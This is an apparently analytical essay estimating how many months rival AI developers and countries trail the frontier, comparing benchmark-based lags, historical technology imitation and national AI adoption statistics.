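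The size of the capability gap also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points when the frontier advanced 6 points a year, and means a gap of about 8 points at the current pace. If AI research speeds up, rivals could stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows.

Other scales need their own conversion from capability gaps to months. The evaluation organisation METR rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, which handle tasks 1.74 times as long. These two figures are consistent, because the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months and 2 to the power of 4.4/5.5 is 1.74.

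Scores can also change later, because new test results alter the whole index. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the gap between them was 10.7 points.

### Chat leaderboards

Some of the smallest reported gaps come from leaderboards on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The Stanford AI Index 2026 reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on such a leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluator Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, which is programming what users see on a web page.

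A gap expressed as a percentage of a leaderboard score is hard to interpret, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing how often voters prefer the leader's answer. Converting either percentage to months requires knowing how fast the top score has been rising.

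Votes also measure something narrower than the other tests. People can judge which web page looks better or which answer is clearer, but many of the differences between leading models appear only in long, difficult tasks. For example, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its release, it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On another test, with 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

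In July 2026, Kimi K3 was ahead of the frontier in front-end coding, four or five months behind on the ECI, and far behind in hacking. The results differ because they measure different abilities. A forecaster should use the lag for the ability that matters to the forecast, which is rarely front-end coding.

### Is the gap closing?

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a trend line through the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined scale. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result after repeating the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks. The average gap across them had stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the models' improvement had come in coding.

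The doubt was justified, because Raschka's estimate, dated 3 December itself, still put the closer of its two open-weight models three months behind.

A combined index can show the gap closing even when the lag in most skills hasn't changed, depending on which tests it includes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against comparing all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the leaders score close to 100% on a test, they have little room to improve, so rivals catch up on that test even if they are just as far behind on harder work. New tests avoid this problem, but their scores are hard to compare with older results.

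Some evidence suggests the lag is narrowing. AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, based on the same short tasks. But AISI warns that the newer figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026. Mozilla's fit also shows open models improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this is the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's and deserves the same doubt.

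### Which way the errors run

Most of the known problems make rivals look closer to the frontier than they are. First, developers don't release everything they build. Epoch AI's September list of frontier models doesn't include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI had singled out in April for one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome weaknesses, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the public one. If the rival also waits three months, the two delays cancel out.

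Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models from two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found a lag of eight months. Its results for individual benchmarks give some idea of why:

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
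|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model did much worse on both non-public tests, as one would expect if its developers had tuned it to public ones. But it did even worse on the hacking test, which is public, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics and science tests are probably also too easy to separate the two models. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

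A few errors make rivals look worse than they are. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The American models were also tested with some safeguards switched off, which let them do things that ordinary users couldn't get them to do. These effects seem small compared with the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

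In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. This can shorten the true replication lag, which counts catching up by copying, but that lag could grow if the leader restricted access to its model. Distillation could also make a rival's model look better than it is, if the copied answers helped more with tests than with other work.

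It is hard to tell how much distillation goes on. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible because public versions of the leading models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. However, GLM-5.2 has the opposite pattern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect it was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, yet CAISI found it only about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Opus 4.8 also came out just 19 days before GLM-5.2, which left little time to distill from it.

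Training compute doesn't show how much distillation helps rivals either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5, and its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times as high. Distillation could explain part of the difference, but so could better training methods, which any developer starting later can use. None of the accusations includes an estimate of how many months distillation saves, which would matter a great deal for predicting what happens if leaders stop offering their best models to the public.

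A developer can match a leader's score with one working copy of its own model, without having the chips to serve millions of users. Releasing the model's weights openly partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because other companies can run the model on their own hardware. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March. Running the models can also be cheap. One attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But a rival that keeps its model closed, or needs millions of copies for its own research, has to get the chips itself. It could match the leader's score within months but take much longer to match the amount of work the leader's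 models can do.

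## How long did rivals take to copy earlier technologies?

Adoption records count the machines in use, regardless of who made them, so they don't show how long rivals took to copy a technology. A smaller body of research studies the producers. Since the 1960s, firms have typically taken one and a half to four years to follow a competitor's new product onto the market. During the Cold War, the superpowers took from a few weeks to five years to match each other's most important weapons and rockets.

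### How soon rivals find out

Rivals have to learn about a technology before they can copy it. In *How Rapidly Does Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American manufacturing firms to study how quickly this happened. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

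Much of this knowledge spreads through conversation. According to *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988), engineers can't find most of the specialised know-how they need in publications. They have to develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

The internet doesn't seem to have made leaks much faster. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) analyses a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders that used similar questions. On average, news of important R&D decisions reached competitors after 15 months, and imitations appeared 19 months after a product's launch. Fewer than 100 of the 423 firms in the main sample gave a time for either event, and in trial interviews firms found it hard to say how fast information had leaked. Over half of the 423 said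 nobody had imitated them in the past ten years, so the 19-month average covers only products that were copied.

The leading AI developers' closest rivals now catch up in roughly three to eight months, which is less time than the firms Mansfield studied took to hear about each other's plans. A rival could hardly catch up that quickly if it started only after hearing of the leader's project. The closest AI rivals are probably working on similar models already, so their replication lag mostly reflects how far their projects trail the leader's. Leaks may shorten that lag.

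### How long imitation takes

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared the cost and time of imitating a product with those of developing the original. The sample was 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation.

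Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost, on average, 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long. For about half the products, however, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or longer than the original had taken. For one product in seven, the imitator saved no money, often because the innovator had experience with related products that outsiders couldn't easily acquire.

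The 70% figure is not a replication lag, because Mansfield and his co-authors started the clock when the imitator began its own research. To get the lag, one also needs to know when that was. Let T be the time the innovator took, s the delay between the innovator's start and the imitator's, and r the imitator's time as a share of T. The imitator then finishes behind the innovator by

s + rT − T.

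Suppose the innovator took three years:

| When the imitator starts | s | r | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch of the original | 36 months | 0.7 | 25 months |
| On hearing of the project | 15 months | 0.7 | 4 months |
| On hearing of the project, with nothing finished to study | 15 months | 1.0 | 15 months |
| At the same time as the innovator | 0 months | 1.0 | None |

The imitator's starting date matters more here than any saving from copying. An early start also reduces that saving, because there is less to copy, so the four-month lag in the second row is optimistic.

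Patents did little to slow imitators down. In Mansfield's study, rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives in over 100 industries, who generally considered a head start better protection for a new product than a patent. AI developers also rely on head starts and secrecy, so patents probably do little to protect them either. The 70% ratio is a less useful guide to AI because it comes from physical products that a competitor could buy and take apart.

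### From 33 years to three

Copying was once nearly as slow as adoption. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products in the United States. They measured how long after a product's commercial introduction later competitors began to enter its market. This interval averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

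Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Larger markets also contributed by giving a second producer more customers.

The time until a competitor enters the market understates the replication lag if the competitor's product is worse than the pioneer's. It overstates the lag if the competitor already knew how to make the product but stayed out because too few people wanted it. Weak demand probably accounts for some of the 33 years. It is much less relevant to AI today, because over a billion people use AI and investors are willing to fund many developers at once.

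Adoption lags also shortened, but they remained much longer than the time rivals took to copy a technology. In 1900 both lags could be measured in decades, so the contrast between decades for users and months for rivals is fairly recent.

### Races between states

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the years in which countries acquired several strategically important technologies. The table below covers four of these technologies and adds the months of the tests and launches.

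| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
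| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month | China, 2003 |

Bostrom also includes intercontinental missiles, which he dates to 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union. The longest gap between the superpowers is five years, for missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The United States had them in 1970 and the Soviet Union in 1975.

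Some of these gaps depend heavily on what counts as a match. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage fusion bomb like the American one of 1952 until November 1955, which makes the gap 37 months instead of nine. But the American device of 1952 was too heavy for any aircraft to carry, while the Soviet bomb of 1953 was a usable weapon. For intercontinental missiles, the choice of milestone can even change which country came first. Bostrom's years fit the dates when the missiles entered service, but the Soviet Union made its first successful long-range test flight in August 1957, 15 months before the United States.

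The short gaps come from races in which both countries had programmes under way before either succeeded. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, so the United States was already working on one when Sputnik went up. The fission bomb took longer to copy, even though Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium design by 1945, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

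Bostrom's list is probably the most useful of the older records for AI, because it gives the lag of the nearest rival, and the rivals had the money and motive to catch up. But it covers one-time achievements, such as launching a first satellite, whereas an AI developer has to match a frontier that keeps moving. Bostrom also chose technologies that states had raced to acquire, so the list can't show how long a rival takes when it doesn't realise there is a race. The lag also depends on the number of competitors. Without the Soviet Union, the American lead in fission bombs would have lasted seven years.

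### Weapons that became harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that catching up with the leading power by copying its weapons has become much harder because weapons are far more complex than they used to be. International relations scholars have often assumed that rising powers can do this quickly. The paper compares Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

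Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, in October 1909, less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap of about twelve years. Gilli and Gilli do not think China's fighters had caught up even then, which would make twelve years a minimum.

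Engines were one of the main obstacles. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. An imitator has to reach that standard in every important part, and stolen blueprints don't contain everything its engineers need to know. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying of this tacit knowledge that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

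Two cases can't establish a general trend, and stealth fighters are among the hardest machines to build. China has also put its own engines in newer J-20s since Gilli and Gilli published their argument. Still, their argument seems to conflict with Agarwal and Gort's finding that imitation became ten times as fast over the twentieth century.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given the different tasks the followers faced. The competitors Agarwal and Gort studied could hire the pioneer's former employees and enter the market with any version that sold, whereas China had to match the performance of a secret weapon and could not hire the team that built it.

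AI models resemble Agarwal and Gort's products more closely. Researchers move between companies, rivals can query each other's public models, and a model that fails on one task in twenty can still be very useful. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have a perfect copy, which is impossible with a jet engine. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to the advanced chips that run the models. Making these chips requires very high precision in thousands of steps, and much of the knowledge is tacit. A country that cannot buy them may need many years to make them, even if its developers are only months behind in designing models.

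### Reproducing GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) was the first detailed study of replication between AI developers. It presents case studies of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first deliberate reproduction of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after GPT-3, with its parameters available to researchers.

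The seven-month lag is counted to December 2020, when DeepMind had produced Gopher. DeepMind did not announce the model until December 2021, so someone following public announcements would have put the lag at 18 months. This is an unusually clear example of an unreleased model making a rival look further behind than it was.

According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3. They also needed people with the right engineering skills, and DeepMind had both.

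Comparing the two projects shows how little of Meta's lag came from the work itself:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | OPT-175B as a share of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million | 14% |
| Estimated computing cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million | 12% |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people | 44% |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days | 85% |

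Meta saved far more money than the typical imitator in Mansfield's sample, partly because it could use newer chips. It saved less time, but the project took under three months. Most of the 23 months passed before Meta began, so in the formula above, s was large and rT was small.

The subject of Cottier's study is the closest match to the present situation, but conditions have changed. In 2020 few organisations were trying to build very large language models, and GPT-3 helped convince others that such models were worth the expense. Many companies now have the chips and staff, and they start on the next generation without waiting for a leader to prove that it will work. A 23-month lag would be surprising for a leading developer today, but less so if the leader found an unexpected method and kept it secret, because its rivals would then have no reason to start work on it.

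### Why production can spread faster than use

To match a leader, a rival needs knowledge, skilled people and equipment in one organisation. It can pursue all three at once, so the delay depends mainly on whichever takes longest to get. For the Soviet bomb this was plutonium, and for most would-be imitators of GPT-3 it was computing power. A rich company or government can often shorten the wait by spending more.

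Users depend on investments by many other people. The economic historian Paul David gives a well-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share took roughly another two decades to reach half. At first, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which meant rearranging the factory or building a new one. Owners had little reason to do this while their old buildings and engines still worked.

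Makers of electrical equipment moved much faster. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and by 1886 George Westinghouse was selling a rival system based on alternating current.

David's figures describe intensity of use, but complementary investments can also delay first use. Trains need track and mobile phones need masts before anyone can use them. Countries that can't afford such networks start late, which raises the average adoption lag.

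Producers and adopters also have different incentives. A developer that falls behind may lose its customers and its best researchers, while a factory owner with a good steam engine could wait for electric motors to become cheaper. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) found that in new consumer and industrial markets, a surge of new firms usually entered before sales began to grow quickly, so several companies could make the product before most potential customers had bought one.

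### When copying took longer than adoption

A technology's use can also spread much faster than its production. China's state airline began flying turbofan-powered American Boeing 707s in 1973. When China's own C919 airliner entered commercial service fifty years later, its engines still came from CFM, a French-American company. An airline could buy the engines with the aircraft and hire people to maintain them, but a Chinese manufacturer would have had to master the materials, machining and testing to make a competitive engine.

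Weapons can follow the same pattern if an ally will sell them. Britain put American-made Polaris missiles to sea in 1968, eight years after the US Navy, and never built an equivalent missile of its own.

The machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced computer chips are a more recent example. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea were using them for mass production by 2019, but in 2025 the Dutch company ASML was still the only one selling them.

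In all of these cases the product was very hard to make, but buyers could use it with a fairly modest investment. Buyers can also start using generative AI with a fairly modest investment. The adoption lag for chatbots, measured from ChatGPT's launch to first use, was a matter of days in most countries, while Chinese developers took 18 months to match GPT-4. Adoption is slower after first use, when firms have to reorganise their work around AI.

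## Does the answer change between firms and countries?

Alibaba took 18 months to match GPT-4, and every other Chinese developer took longer, so China's lag is 18 months. A country's replication lag is that of its fastest developer, while its rate of AI use is the share of its people who use AI. A single company can therefore change a country's rank in AI development very quickly, but its rank in AI use changes noticeably only when many people start or stop using AI.

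### Two invented countries

Suppose that country A has four AI developers and country B has three. The table shows how far behind the frontier each developer is.

| | Developers' lags (months) | Shortest lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0, 1, 2 and 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Country B | 7, 8 and 12 | 7 | 9 |

The leader's nearest rival, in the same country, is one month behind. Country B is seven months behind, and B's average developer is nine months behind. All three are replication lags from the same data, and they differ only in who counts as the follower.

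The national figures also don't fully show how individual developers rank. Country A is ahead of country B, but A's slowest developer is behind two of B's. If a new developer opened in country B with a model 15 months behind, B's average lag would rise to 10.5 months, but its national lag would stay at seven. If the leader in country A closed down, the developer one month behind it would become the leader, and country B would be six months behind even though its models had not improved.

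In the notation for replication lags, a country reaches capability level x on the earliest date R(j, x) among its developers j. Different developers can be first at different levels, so a country's average lag can be shorter than that of any developer in it. Suppose one developer takes 5 months to match the first level and 11 months to match the second, while another in the same country takes 11 months and then 5. Each developer's lag averages 8 months, but the country's lag is 5 months at both levels.

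Similarly, in China, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each been the first Chinese company to match at least one of the frontier models since GPT-4, so China's average lag is shorter than any of theirs. A country with many developers is also more likely to have one that does unusually well, so its lag will tend to be shorter even if its typical developer is no better than those elsewhere.

### The lags of individual companies

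Epoch AI's index allows the same calculation for companies. The table compares each company's best model with a trend line through frontier models' scores from May 2024 to February 2026. A negative lag means the company was ahead of the line.

| Company | Country of owner | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | −1.6 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | −0.6 | 7.2 |
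| xAI | United States | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | China | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | France | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | United States | 5.0 | 19.5 |

Much of the variation comes from the release cycle. Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both date from February 2025, just before and just after a release that cut its lag by almost six months. A single reading for one company can therefore be very misleading. National figures are steadier when several developers release models at different times.

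The differences among American companies are larger than the average gap of seven months between the United States and China. In February 2026 Meta was 19.5 months behind the trend line, further than DeepSeek or Alibaba had been at any point in the period. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold the American lead over China, and other American developers do not necessarily share it.

### Countries that build AI and countries that use it

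Microsoft has published estimates of both quantities for the same countries. Its comparison of models dates from late 2025, and its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

| Country | Lag of its best model | Share of people using AI | Rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 28.3% | 24th |
| China | 5.3 months | 26.5% or less | Below 30th |
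| Israel | 11.6 months | 36.1% | 12th |
| Singapore | No model in the top 200 | 60.9% | 2nd |
| United Arab Emirates | No model in the top 200 | 64.0% | 1st |

The other four countries with a model in the top 200 were France, South Korea, Britain and Canada. Among all seven, the United States ranked sixth in use and China last, although they were the top two in model development. Israel ranked third in use and last in model development.

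Income predicts use much better. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates, Misra, Wang and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's income per head and its share of AI users (1 would mean identical rankings). The United States and Denmark use less AI than their incomes would suggest. The Emirates use more, and Microsoft attributes this partly to trust. About 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and the government had put AI into public services years before ChatGPT.

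South Korea is an example of how a foreign developer can raise a country's use of AI. The growth there did not require a Korean company to catch up with OpenAI, whose own models improved at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a benchmark drawn from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second. Microsoft also credits government policy and a fashion for AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, so it is hard to say how much the better Korean contributed.

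AI use has continued to rise in 2026. Microsoft's second-quarter figures put it at 73.3% in the Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 18.8% worldwide, according to a September 2026 report from the Thai news site RYT9. South Korea reached 40.6% and ranked 12th (Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, gives the same figures in English). The United States reached 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The US share grew by 1.7 percentage points in three months, so the stall in the title of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) applies only to the country's rank, which stayed at 21st.

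These shares also imply a time lag in use. Canada's share was 33.5% in the first half of 2025, and the United States had not quite reached that level a year later. The United States was therefore about a year behind Canada in using AI, even though Canada's best model was several months behind the American one.

Comparisons of AI use between groups of countries depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The difference between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. The ratio barely changed. The North's usage rate was 1.75 times the South's at the start and 1.78 times at the end, so use grew by nearly the same proportion in both groups.

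### How Microsoft estimates use

Microsoft doesn't survey people about AI. It starts with usage data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share them, and counts visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues then scale the result up to a whole country:

share of AI users = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to computers × adjustment for phones.

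The estimate excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of use a month. This appears to mean computer use rather than AI use, because the stated purpose is to leave out people who hardly use the device and would lower the estimate.

In some countries, particularly in Europe, most users don't share their data. Misra and colleagues therefore mix the country's figure with the world average, and give the average more weight where fewer people share. Suppose 40% of the users in a country's sample use AI, the world average is 20%, and people there share data at half the usual rate. The mixed figure is 30%. Mixing makes countries look more alike than they are, but it probably can't explain why so many European countries rank above the United States, because it pulls countries with high use down towards the average.

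The adjustment for phones is probably the weakest step. It assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their web browsing in general, and that using AI on a computer makes someone no more or less likely to use it on a phone. If 20% of people use AI on each device, the second assumption gives a total of 36%, after subtracting the 4% who use both. If the same people use AI on both devices, the true total is 20%. Misra and colleagues expect only a slight overestimate, but the possible error is large.

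Coverage is another problem. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. For China, Misra and colleagues give both an average of 15.4% over months going back to late 2024 and a level of 20% after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in early 2025. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia and Tanzania, have identical estimates because Microsoft had too little data to separate them.

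Even a perfect national average would mix internet access with interest in AI. About 10% of people in Pakistan use AI, but the share is 33% among those with internet access. In Zambia the figures are 12% and 34%. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access in the study, an average of 23% of people with access use AI, slightly more than the 20% elsewhere. The low national figures for these countries therefore seem to come mostly from a lack of internet access.

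The estimates are good enough to show that the Emirates use far more AI per person than the United States. A difference of one or two points, such as the one between the United States and Italy in early 2026, is too small to treat as real.

### Is Europe behind?

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. The estimate depends on a single model, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, so it uses one company's replication lag as the whole continent's. Magistral Medium scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88%. Mistral was 17.8 months behind on Epoch AI's index by February 2026, so Europe's lag had probably grown too.

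The answer also depends on which companies count as European. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Negele and colleagues don't count its models as European because an American company owns it. If they assigned developers by location, Europe's lag would be close to zero whenever Google was at the frontier. Ownership seems the better test for forecasting who would direct a laboratory's work in normal times. Location could matter more in a crisis, since the British government has legal power over buildings and staff in London.

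On adoption, Negele and colleagues find a mixed picture and conclude that Europe is probably somewhat behind the United States. Microsoft's estimates for individual users point the other way for much of the continent:

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI, early 2026 (Microsoft) | From 48.6% in Norway to 31.1% in Germany and 30.2% in Italy | 31.3% |
| Firms that use AI, official surveys | 13.5% in the EU, 2024 | About 8%, April 2025 |
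| Companies that use AI in at least one part of the business, 2024 (McKinsey) | 80% | 82% for North America |
| Use of Anthropic's models | Lower, even in France and Germany | Higher |

The official surveys used different questions. The American figure covers only AI used to produce goods or services during a two-week period, so it would be lower than the European one even if firms behaved identically. Anthropic's data cover only its own customers. None of these measures settles the comparison between the US and Europe, and differences within Europe are much larger than most of the differences between the two. Negele and colleagues report that 24% of Danish firms used AI in 2024, compared with 4% of Romanian firms, and that large EU firms were almost four times as likely to use it as small ones.

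### People, firms and profits

"Adoption" can refer to people who have used AI, firms that use it, or firms that have benefited from it. The latest American figures for people and firms differ widely, and McKinsey's figure for profits comes from a different group of companies.

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Working-age Americans who use generative AI, second quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | 33.0% |
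| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) | 16% |
| US businesses that use AI, reported in December 2026 (Census Bureau) | About 25% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit, 2026 (McKinsey) | 37% |

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) is a survey of employees, and its 53% includes people who used AI only a few times in a year. Microsoft's lower figure is based on recorded use and covers everyone of working age, including people without jobs. The share of people who use AI every day, 16%, is probably more useful for forecasting productivity.

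Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites the Census Bureau's figure. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, so the national figure understates adoption in those industries and overstates it in the many others where AI is still uncommon.

A survey of firms can give a much lower number than a survey of employees because most firms are small. If an economy has 99 firms of 10 workers each and one firm of 1,000 workers, and only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use AI but about half of all workers are employed by a firm that uses it. Forecasts of output should generally give large firms more weight, since they produce more.

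According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies report some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that has not risen. This is higher than the share of American businesses that use AI, because AI users make up much more of McKinsey's sample. About 78% of organisations in its survey for 2024 used AI, a figure that Misra and colleagues also cite. If that share hasn't fallen since, fewer than half of the AI users in the sample have seen any effect on profit. The 37% could also include companies whose profits changed very little, because an effect of any size counts.

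Adoption lags also depend on whether we measure countries, businesses or people. Measured from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the adoption lag of the United States is zero, because Americans used it on the first day. Four years later, about three quarters of American businesses still don't use AI. Unless many of them tried it and stopped, the median business has an adoption lag of over four years and growing. In the United Arab Emirates, more than half of working-age people were already using AI in the first half of 2025, so the median working-age person there started within three years of the launch.

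### When a country is the right unit

Treating a country as one competitor makes sense if its government can direct its developers. Suppose the government of country A takes control of all four of its AI developers. The leader's closest rivals, one and two months behind, now answer to the same government. Its nearest independent rival is in country B, so its head start has grown from one month to seven without any technical progress. Whether a leading developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage may therefore depend on how likely its government is to step in.

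China is closer to this situation than the United States is, but it hasn't reached it yet. Negele and colleagues describe state-mandated data sharing between Chinese companies and a central plan that places data centres near large power supplies. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still release competing models.

Export rules are another reason to group developers by country, because they affect all of a country's developers at once. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked sales to China of the most advanced machines for printing chips, which slowed Chinese chipmaking as a whole. Export rules can also help a country's developers. An agreement with the United States could allow the United Arab Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, which would greatly help any developer there trying to build a frontier model.

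Governments can also pool computing power. According to the data that Negele and colleagues use, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power, China 14% and the EU 5%. These shares are rough, since the data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresent government machines. If country B combined the chips of its three developers, its lag would still be seven months at first, because it would still have only the same three models. It would benefit later if it used the combined chips to train a better model than any of the three developers could have trained alone.

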